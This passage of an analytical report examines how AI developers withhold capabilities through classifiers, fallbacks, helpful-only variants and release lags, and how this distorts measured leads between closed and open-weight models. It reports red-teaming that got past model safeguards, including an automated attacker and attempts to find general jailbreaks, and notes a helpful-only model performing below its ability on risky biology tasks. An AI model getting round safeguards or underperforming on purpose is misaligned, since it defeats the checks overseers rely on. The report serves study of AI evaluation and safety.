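Fable 5 actually scored 84.3 percent. Chance may explain some of the shortfall. The interrupted tasks may also have been unusually hard, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task. Fable 5 lost 70 percent of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, even though the fallback triggered in only a fifth of the trials.

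In cybersecurity, customers lose the whole advantage. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench. Anthropic did not publish separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 because it considers the product nearly identical to Opus 4.8 in this field. On the Firefox test, customers therefore had a model that succeeded a tenth as often as the one Anthropic's partners were using. The cybersecurity classifiers also block some ordinary engineering, such as the ProgramBench task of rebuilding a program from its compiled form.

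The loss in biology and chemistry is harder to measure. Anthropic sent most requests in these fields, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8, which scored only a few points below Mythos 5 on several of the company's tests. In organic chemistry, for example, Opus 4.8 scored 86.2 percent and Mythos 5 scored 90.1. But in a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's to those of Opus models about 80 percent of the time. This preference rate doesn't measure how much better Mythos 5 is at the task, but it suggests that a researcher with an open-ended question may lose more than the benchmark scores imply.

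### How often the fallback triggers

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions triggered a fallback. That is an average over all customers, most of whom probably never ask about software vulnerabilities or proteins, but a security engineer might trigger the fallback every day.

Most general benchmarks contain little that the classifiers would block, so Fable 5's scores on them should be close to Mythos 5's. On a benchmark that does trigger the classifiers, the score depends on how the tester handles blocked requests. With the fallback on, some of the answers credited to Fable 5 come from Opus 4.8. With it off, which is the default in the programming interface, blocked tasks would presumably count as failures. On Terminal-Bench, the same weights could score 88 percent without the classifiers, 84 percent with the fallback on, and only about 70 percent with it off,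 well below Opus 4.8. The 70 percent figure assumes that Fable 5 matches Mythos 5 in the trials that aren't blocked.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, tested Fable 5 with the fallback on. It placed Fable 5 four points above Opus 4.8 on its index, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article found no independent evaluation of Mythos 5 to compare with that result. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested early versions of Mythos 5 and shared its conclusions with Anthropic. The institute found them about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and better than the strongest fully public model it had tested. Invited testers can therefore measure a gap that does not appear in public rankings.

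### A safeguard that users could not see

When Fable 5 launched, it gave weaker help with building frontier language models, such as designing large training systems or specialized chips, and did not tell users it was doing so. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, drew attention to the system card passage that disclosed this restriction. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to the news site Silicon Canals.

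Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that the safeguard would avoid speeding up developers who were willing to break this rule and might lack adequate protections of their own. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted Anthropic's right to impose its visible filters, which seemed quite sensitive, but called the hidden restriction the damaging part. Anthropic soon apologized, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests now visibly go to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

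A hidden restriction is especially hard to detect with a benchmark because it looks like a lack of ability. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on frontier AI development in its first days might have concluded that the model was poor at it. The tester would have needed an unrestricted version for comparison to find the real cause. A benchmark of small research tasks might not have triggered the safeguard, since Anthropic aimed it narrowly at frontier-scale work.

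### Project Glasswing's terms

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the members of Project Glasswing, its program for giving its strongest models to organizations that defend important software. Members that already had Mythos Preview could switch at launch. Mythos 5 cost them the same as Fable 5 cost its customers, and less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned to add more partners in consultation with the US government and to let other cybersecurity organizations apply for access.

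Business customers of both products must let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. The company promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person reads it.

Partners with vetted access to a model can still lack some of its abilities. Glasswing members received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. For selected biologists, Anthropic planned a version that lifted the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones.

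Later releases gave more people access to the restricted abilities. In September, Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. It also offered its business customers Claude Security, a tool that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest repairs for a person to review. These customers could use the restricted model only for this purpose. With the 5.2 models, Anthropic invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos through two verification programs. Changes like these can narrow the gap in access even if the public model doesn't become more capable.

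### Helpful-only versions

Mythos 5 still refuses most harmful requests. In tests of single requests, it gave a harmless response 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 96.9 percent for Fable 5. These refusals come mainly from the model's training, so they remain when Anthropic lifts the outer classifiers. Helpful-only versions skip that part of training, so their weights differ somewhat from the finished product's.

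Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for many of its tests of biological and chemical risk, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. The company did not directly compare this version with the finished one but expected their abilities to be similar. Even the helpful-only version considered refusing or performed below its ability on a small share of risky biology tasks, so its results could slightly understate the danger.

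Anthropic built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 to look for weaknesses in the company's safeguards. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards. If the ordinary version of Opus 4.7 had refused to attack another system, customers could not have used it this way.

A general benchmark would show little difference between a helpful-only model and the finished product, because both rarely refuse ordinary questions. Mythos 5 refused only 0.03 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. A set of harmful requests would show the difference immediately, but outsiders can't make that comparison unless the developer gives them the helpful-only version, as Anthropic does for some of its external testers.

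### Features that a company shows but does not sell

In March 2023, OpenAI introduced GPT-4, a model that could process images as well as text. In a demonstration, the company's president, Greg Brockman, photographed a hand-drawn sketch of a website, and GPT-4 wrote the code for it. But at first customers could send only text. OpenAI tested image input with Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, and began offering it to paying ChatGPT users in late September, about six months after the announcement. During that time, the company worked on reducing risks such as people using the model to identify strangers from photographs.

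In OpenAI's tests, the missing image input affected GPT-4's scores on some exams but not others. On the mathematics part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, GPT-4 scored 163 out of 170 with image input and 157 without it. Its bar exam score was the same either way.

A similar delay followed the announcement of GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI published images that the model itself had generated, some with long passages of readable text, but ChatGPT continued to use a separate image model, DALL-E 3, until March 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times during those ten months, so the image generator it released may have been better than the one it first showed.

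Text benchmarks can't detect a missing image feature, and outsiders can't run an image benchmark on a product that accepts only text. In these two cases the public knew what was missing because OpenAI had demonstrated it. If a company keeps a feature secret, outsiders have no reason to look for it.

### Less computation per question

Reasoning models usually do better when they can work longer on a question, so a company can get better results from a model than its customers do by spending more on each answer. OpenAI's o3 is the best-known example, though a confusing one. In December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported 75.7 percent at the preview's lower compute setting and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation.

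The o3 that OpenAI sold in April 2025 did much worse, scoring 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium effort, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, often because it ran out of time. It got 82 percent of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles a model finishes first tend to be easier.

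OpenAI confirmed that the released product could not use as much computation as the preview, but it also said that the two were different models, so comparing them does not by itself show how much OpenAI had cut the computation. The preview's training had included 75 percent of the ARC-AGI dataset, while OpenAI had not trained the released version on it directly. The released version could also process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for conversation and other product uses.

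Epoch's formula gives a rough estimate of how much computation mattered. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the drop from 87.5 to 53 percent corresponds to almost 9 points on the Capabilities Index, or more than seven months of progress at the recent pace. The preview's two settings, which differed only in computation, are just under 4 points apart. The other 5 points separate the preview's lower setting from the released model at medium effort, which differed in training, tuning and possibly computation. More than half of the apparent loss may therefore have little to do with computation.

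ARC Prize could detect the difference only because OpenAI had let it test the preview. A public benchmark normally measures the product as sold. This is the right measure for customers, but it does not show what the developer could get from the same weights with a bigger budget.

Companies also publish scores that customers can't reproduce. Mythos 5 scored 59 percent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, but it spent longer on some questions than the one hour that the public interface allows. It also scored 79.4 percent on the longest version of the GraphWalks test, which requires more text than the interface accepts. Such a score and an outsider's test of another model differ in working conditions as well as in the model tested.

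### Tools, permissions and teams of agents

Tools can make as much difference as a new model. On a test of answering questions about long professional documents, Mythos 5 met 72.7 percent of the graders' criteria without tools and 87.6 percent when it could run code and crop images. The older Mythos Preview scored 85.4 percent with tools, higher than Mythos 5 without them.

Several copies of a model can also work together. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, one Mythos 5 agent scored 88.0 percent, while a lead agent that could create and direct others scored 93.3 percent. A fixed team of ten beat a single agent by 4.2 points and was 2.7 times as fast, although it used more computation. The benefit was greatest on difficult problems. The team took slightly longer on the typical easier question because the agents had to coordinate.

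Customers can build such teams too, so the ability is not withheld in the same sense as Mythos 5's hacking skills. But most will not pay for hundreds of agents, while a developer already owns or rents many chips and can use them without paying the retail price. A public benchmark can measure a team's effect if the tester builds a similar team and can afford to run it.

Staff permissions, such as access to private code and training systems, are harder to reproduce. Benchmarks run on the public product wouldn't show how useful the model is with that access. The closest published measure is CoBench, which outsiders can't run because it depends on Anthropic's internal records.

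### Smaller copies of a larger model

Several of Field's interviewees expected a compromise in which a company keeps a large model private and sells a smaller one distilled from it. Meta set a partial precedent in April 2025, when it released Llama 4 Maverick, which it had trained with the help of a much larger model called Behemoth. Meta published some of Behemoth's scores but did not release the model, which was still in training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Behemoth scored 73.7 percent and Maverick 69.8.

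Public benchmarks can measure a distilled model as well as any other, but the scores reveal little about the original. The distilled model may come close to the original on well-known tests but fall further behind on unusual problems, which the distillation covered less thoroughly. Without Meta's own figures, outsiders could not have told how much better Behemoth was than Maverick.

Distillation also withholds ability more permanently than classifiers do. Fable 5's full hacking ability remains on Anthropic's servers, and the company can make it available by changing a policy. A determined user may also get past the safeguards. Participants in an outside competition found no general method for doing so in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, but the UK AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test. A distilled model contains only what the smaller network learned, so getting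 the rest of the original's ability requires access to the original.

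## How unequal release lags distort measured leads

Dating a capability by its public release makes every developer look less advanced than it is. This distorts the comparison between two developers only if one waits longer than the other to release, and the error in the measured lead equals the difference between their delays.

### The formula

Suppose developer A first has a capability internally at time tA and releases a model with it after a lag of dA. Developer B has the same capability at tB and releases it after dB. A's true lead is tB − tA. The measured lead is the difference between the two release dates:

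(tB + dB) − (tA + dA) = (tB − tA) + (dB − dA)

The measured lead equals the true lead plus the follower's release lag minus the leader's. If both developers wait the same time, such as six months, the lags cancel and the gap between release dates equals the true lead, however long the wait. The measured lead is too small when the leader waits longer and too large when the follower does.

| Case | A has it | A releases | B has it | B releases | True lead of A | Measured lead of A |
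|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lags | January | April | June | September | 5 months | 5 months |
| Leader waits longer | January | July | June | July | 5 months | 0 |
| Leader waits much longer | January | September | June | July | 5 months | −2 months |
| Follower waits longer | January | February | June | December | 5 months | 10 months |
| Leader never releases | January | Never | June | July | 5 months | None |

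If A holds its model from January to July and B holds its own from June to July, the formula gives a measured lead of 5 + (1 − 6) = 0 months. The companies appear to have reached the capability at the same time, although A had it five months earlier. If A waits until September, B appears to have been first. If the lags are reversed, so that A waits one month and B waits six, A's five-month lead looks like ten.

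If A never releases its model, its lag never ends and there is no measured lead. A chart of released models shows B reaching that capability first. Anthropic's Model 2 is one such case. A company that keeps one model private usually sells a later one that is at least as good, and the lag for that level of capability ends when it does. Each lag in the formula therefore applies to a level of capability and may span more than one model.

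Even when every company's release lag is the same, the measured lead can be out of date. A chart drawn in December from models that all waited six months shows where the companies stood in June, so it misses any growth in the lead since then. If the leader, company A, gains 14 index points a year and company B gains 10, the gap grows by 4 points a year and the chart understates it by 2.

### Who reached the level of GPT-5.5 Pro first?

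Applying the formula to real companies can change which one appears to be ahead. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 on the Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 162.5, a difference well inside the margin of error. OpenAI released its model on April 23 and Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, so by release date OpenAI reached this level 47 days earlier.

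But Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview since February 24. If that model was already as good as Fable 5, Anthropic's lag was 105 days, and

OpenAI's true lead = 47 + OpenAI's lag − 105 = OpenAI's lag − 58 days

OpenAI was first only if it had GPT-5.5 Pro for more than 58 days before releasing it. That is possible, but it would mean that OpenAI already had GPT-5.5 Pro when it released the weaker GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5. The February version of Mythos Preview was unfinished and may have been weaker than Fable 5, which would shorten Anthropic's lag and make it more likely that OpenAI was first. Outsiders can't tell which company led without knowing when OpenAI first had GPT-5.5 Pro.

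The same dates show why the lag for a group of companies must be measured separately. For closed developers as a group, the lag runs from the day the first of them has a capability to the day the first of them sells it. Here it was 58 days, from Anthropic's internal use on February 24 to OpenAI's release on April 23, a little more than half of the 105 days that Anthropic's own customers waited. Competition among closed developers shortens the group's lag, so using the slowest company's delay to adjust a comparison would overcorrect.

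### Published gaps between closed and open-weight models

Most published leads of this kind compare the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's servers, with the best open-weight ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 percent interval 1.1 to 5.3). The gap in capability was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). At times the gap had closed entirely. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

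Epoch's next estimate, for the first five months of 2026, was the gap of four months and 8 points described earlier, or six months under a stricter test of when an open model has caught up. The gap seems to be larger in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, and the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's work on the subject, also mentions a gap of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

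Government testers got similar results for Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found it about as good on short hacking tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on a network, it only matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, but only to the older GPT-5.2 overall. Going by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall.

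The largest estimate of the gap between open and closed models comes from private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open model did. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched several of its scores with R1 on January 20, 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

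The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. Some of the "private" questions were also partly exposed to closed developers, which would inflate their models' scores. Still, Epoch AI reports the same pattern and suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

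A measured lead also depends on the date from which it is counted back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each open model to the first closed one with the same score on an Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Epoch's cyber estimate may contain a similar delay. Summarizing it in *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write that today's best open model matches the top closed ones from "6-7 months ago", which seems to be counted back from October. Z.ai had announced that model, GLM-5.3, two months earlier, so the gap at its announcement may have been only four or five months.

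### Why open-weight developers may wait less

These estimates all measure the time from one public release to another. They measure the true lead accurately only if closed and open developers hold back finished models for about the same time, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, from August 2026, guessed that Z.ai takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Interconnects considered this difference probably the largest reason Chinese models seem to keep up. While an American company tests a finished model, a Chinese competitor can keep improving its own, and the two models may then reach customers at about the same time.

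Z.ai has reasons to release its models quickly. Its scores on well-known benchmarks directly affect its share price, according to Interconnects, and help it raise capital. Its flagship models handle only text and serve a narrower range of uses, so it has less to finish before a release. It also has less to lose from sharing its models, since its leading competitors probably have better ones already.

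The dates of Z.ai's releases fit this account. The company gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on June 13 (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*) and published the weights three days later. GLM-5.3, which used the same base model with much longer post-training, followed after 62 days. Unless Z.ai already had a finished GLM-5.3 when it released GLM-5.2, the new model was at most two months old when it came out.

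That is still weak evidence about the lag. The three days in June separate two kinds of public access, and Z.ai has not said when its own staff began using either model. "Days, not months" is a well-informed observer's judgment. Closed developers differ from one another too. According to Interconnects, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is probably closer to the Chinese companies than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

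Open-weight developers may also be releasing models more slowly. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Subscribers could use the model during the delay, so GLM-5.3 appears two weeks later in estimates that date open models by the release of their weights than in estimates that date them by first public access.

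### The gaps after correction

Turning the formula round gives

true lead = measured lead + closed developers' lag − open developers' lag

The table applies this to the published gaps under three assumptions about the difference in release lag. The lags would differ by one month if closed developers waited six weeks to release a model, roughly as OpenAI did with Astra, and open developers waited two weeks. They would differ by three months if closed developers waited three and a half months, as Anthropic did between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and open developers still waited two weeks. The last column assumes that open developers wait longer than closed ones.

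| Published gap | As measured | Closed lag 1 month longer | Closed lag 3 months longer | Open lag 1 month longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| The same, stricter test | 6 months | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Barry, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 7–8 | 9–10 | 5–6 |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months | 9–11 | 11–13 | 7–9 |

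For general ability in early 2026, a correction between the first two seems most likely. The closed group's release lag was about 58 days at the level of GPT-5.5 Pro. If open developers waited two weeks, the difference was about a month and a half, which would raise Epoch's measured lead from four months to five and a half. This estimate depends on one well-dated case and one guess about open developers, so the true figure could easily be a month or two higher or lower.

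The table probably corrects too little for the period before 2025. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for about six months before release. If open developers also waited two weeks then, the difference in release lags at GPT-4's level was five and a half months, and a measured gap of three and a half months would become nine. But a single well-known delay can't represent nearly three years of releases.

The choice of benchmark affects the measured lead as much as the correction for release lag does. Moving from public to private benchmarks adds about four months to the gap, and Epoch's stricter rule adds two. These errors are separate from the release lag, so each needs its own correction. If the private benchmarks are accurate and closed developers also wait three months longer to release their models, the true lead is around a year.

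Correcting the measured lead between two specific models takes less guesswork. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, and Raschka found it level with Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 175 days earlier. Adding the 105 days Anthropic had Fable 5 before release gives a true lead of 280 days, minus the time Amazon had Ergo before release. The lead is about nine months if Amazon released Ergo immediately and about eight if it waited a month. Raschka's figures also put Amazon nearly three months behind Moonshot, the leading Chinese open-weight developer, but part of that gap could be due to Amazon testing its model for longer than Moonshot did before release.

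The correction is least certain for hacking, because Anthropic restricted this ability even after it released Fable 5. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview had been the first to do. They did not say that the two models are equally good at it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, which was

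- 171 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview,
- 129 days after Anthropic's partners received it, and
- 66 days after the public received Fable 5, with most of its hacking ability blocked.

The longest of these intervals is the best indicator of Anthropic's research lead. Software companies in the partner program had 129 days to look for flaws before attackers could use a similar open model. A chart of general releases would show the shortest interval, even though ordinary customers did not receive the ability on that date.

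### From months to index points

At the two rates of progress given earlier, 6 index points a year before reasoning models and 14 since, unequal lags hide the following amounts:

| Extra lag of closed developers | Points hidden at 6 a year | Points hidden at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 3 | 7 |

Epoch's 8-point gap for early 2026 becomes about 9 points if the release lags differ by one month and 11.5 if they differ by three. The correction to the 2025 estimate of 7 points is small compared with that estimate's uncertainty interval, which runs from 0 to 14. Even a six-month difference in lags would add only 3 points at the slower rate.

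This conversion assumes that the frontier rises steadily, but companies release improvements in jumps. On February 24, 2026, the best public closed model was GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.2 points, and the best public open model was Kimi K2.5, at 148.2, so the measured gap was 8 points. If Mythos Preview was already at Fable 5's level of 162.5, the best closed model, released or not, was more than 14 points ahead of the best public open model.

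By April 23, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro and Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151. The measured gap had grown from 8 to almost 11 points, mainly because OpenAI had made hidden capability public. But if no closed developer had anything better than Mythos Preview by then, the real distance between open and closed models had shrunk from over 14 points to between 11 and 12. These estimates of the real distance compare private closed models with published open ones, so any better models that Chinese developers had in private would make it smaller on both dates.

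A single release also widened the measured gap in September. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of five points on Epoch's index as of September 1, which matches the difference between Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Fable 5.1 went on sale that day, and Mantell and Stewart's October newsletter rates it level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166. Kimi K3 scored 157, so the gap grew to about nine points. The size of the jump is uncertain because the two scores date from different months. But it reflected the release date rather than a four-point advance in Anthropic's research in one day, so an average over several months, like Epoch's, is a safer guide than the gap on any one day.

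### Whether the gap is closing

Unequal lags can also create a false trend if they change over time. If closed developers start releasing their models sooner, the measured gap grows even if their true lead has not changed. If they start waiting longer, open models seem to be catching up.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap really is closing. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. They took eight and a half months to match o1, released in September 2024, and less than five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of AI agents in November 2025. The paper concludes that the time has halved with each era.

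They also answer the objection that safety testing now delays closed models and makes the latest catch-up look too fast. They point out that long delays are not new, since GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Assuming that Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February, they estimate the delay before Fable 5 at 114 days.

The formula supports them on this point. The catch-up time fell by 3.7 months between the last two eras. Unequal lags could explain all of that only if the difference between closed and open lags had grown by the same amount. That is about as long as the whole 114-day delay, so closed developers would have needed to release their models almost immediately in 2024, and OpenAI's work on o1 suggests that they did not. The weakness in this argument is that neither comparison includes GPT-4 or Mythos Preview, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how long it had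 Opus 4.5 before releasing it.

Other estimates suggest that the gap has grown. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, though Epoch changed its method in between. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Faster releases by closed developers could account for some of that growth. If OpenAI had o1's abilities for four months longer before release than it would hold back a similar model today, the measured gap would have grown by four months with no change in OpenAI's true lead.

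How successful R1 looks depends on what OpenAI had in private. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. OpenAI's release lag for o1 was at most ten months, counting from the first evidence of the project behind it, and DeepSeek's lag for R1 is unknown. If DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was ready, OpenAI's true lead was between four and fourteen months.

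## What private use adds once AI speeds up AI research

A release lag can lengthen a developer's lead when the unreleased model is good enough to help with AI research, because only the developer can use that help until the release. The lead formula in the previous section leaves out this effect. In that formula, a lag hides part of the lead from outsiders but doesn't change its length.

### A simple model

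Suppose a leading developer uses a new model privately for a few months and then releases it. Meanwhile, its competitors do their research with the best models on sale. The leader gains

extra lead per cycle = release lag × (speed-up with the private model − speed-up rivals get from public models)

A speed-up of 2 means that a company's AI improves twice as fast as it would if AI did none of the research. With a lag of three months and speed-ups of 2 and 1.5, the extra lead is

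3 × (2 − 1.5) = 1.5 months

In those three months the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in six months without AI, while its competitors make four and a half months' worth. The gap is therefore 1.5 months of progress at the unassisted pace. Once competitors can buy the model and also work at double speed, they need about three weeks to make that much progress.

| Release lag | Speed-up, private model | Speed-up, rivals | Extra lead |
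|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 months |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 months |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 months |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 months |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.5 | 3 months |

Only the difference between the speed-ups matters. If AI made everybody's research ten times as fast, private use would add nothing.

The formula assumes that the leader gets the full benefit of its model throughout the lag. In practice, staff need time to learn what a new model can do, and the improvements they find reach the next model only after a training run. Most of the benefit of a three-month head start may therefore appear after the release. It still counts as a benefit of private use, because a competitor that buys the model on release day faces the same delay.

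The formula also assumes that competitors have no private models and can use public models as well as the developer can. The second assumption probably overstates how well competitors can use public models. Fable 5's safeguards route requests about building frontier language models to an older model, and customers pay retail prices for work that a developer does on its own chips. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, names large budgets for running models and early access as sources of a growing research advantage.

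### When the gain fades and when it repeats

After the release, everyone has the same model and works at the same speed, so the extra lead stops growing. Competitors can then reduce it by hiring the leader's staff, training on the new model's outputs, or finding the same ideas themselves.

But the leader may already have another unreleased model. On September 8, 2026, five days after Astra went on sale, OpenAI credited its Navier–Stokes proof to a next-generation model "significantly more capable" than Astra, as quoted by Liberty. What matters most for competitors is whether such a private lead compounds faster than the advances behind it spread to everyone else.

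A small extension of the formula shows what the answer depends on. If the leader gains *g* months in each cycle and competitors recover a share *r* of the accumulated extra lead before the next one ends, the extra lead settles at

g / r

If each cycle adds 1.5 months to the lead and competitors recover half the extra lead before the next, the extra lead is 1.5 months after the first cycle, 2.25 after the second, and never more than 3. If competitors recover nothing, it grows by 1.5 months per cycle, or six months a year if the leader always has a better model in private. By the estimate given earlier, Anthropic had one for between 61 and 74 percent of the time from late February to mid-August 2026. If a leader had one for that share of a year and competitors recovered nothing, a difference of 0.5 between the speed-ups would add around four months to its lead.

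The extra lead can also grow faster than this if each private model speeds up research more than the one before. People often call this *recursive self-improvement*, but METR (2026) says in a July note that the term causes confusion. Some writers use it whenever a model's abilities help improve the next model, and others only when this effect is very strong. Under the first definition, OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing it by the summer of 2026.

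### OpenAI's figures

On September 6, OpenAI published measurements of how its research staff use AI agents. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for less time than the humans worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth.

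eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the 3.1 figure to 24.8 hours of agent running time per human workday, added up over all the agents working at once. The total counts time spent on dead ends the same as time spent on discoveries, and it includes helper agents started by other agents.

OpenAI's success rates are more informative. The company had an AI agent classify other agents' sessions by how long the task would have taken a person and whether the attempt succeeded, leaving out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Yet more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

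OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August. It warned that AI agents don't account for all of the increase, because its supply of computing power had grown too. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments had fewer visitors in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This is a smaller sign of the agents' effect, but it is harder to attribute to added computing power.

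The August restrictions on Astra were close to an experiment. As described earlier, Astra-class use fell by 59 percent, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. This raised the other models' own allotment by only 17.2 percent, which implies that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analyzed, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. The restrictions therefore moved most of the freed computing to other projects and left little of it idle. However, the chips were used to train and test models, so the figures don't show how much slower researchers became with less help from Astra.

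The only public estimate of what private access to Astra was worth is Sottiaux's statement that his team moved some plans up by six months, from the middle of 2027 to OpenAI's developer conference that autumn. By the formula, gaining six months during a lag of about six weeks would require the private speed-up to exceed the public one by 4, which is far more than anyone has measured for a whole company. The statement makes more sense as a description of particular software products, since coding is a large part of that work. A new schedule also reflects help the team expects to get later.

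### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR tried to measure how much AI had sped up a whole company. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave the team free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

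The published part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Other ways of analyzing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. From all its evidence, METR estimated an acceleration of about 2 times for well-specified tasks and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

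When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Unreleased models had a large effect on the result. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which put private and public models on the same timeline. The data from public models alone are consistent with one jump, with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the newest private models rule this out, and notes that they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The release lag therefore hid some of the evidence that progress had sped up.

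In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart under several other assumptions. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data almost as well as a steeper line throughout. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. These are one person's fits to a published chart with wide error bars, so they mainly show that the public data aren't enough to determine when the acceleration began.

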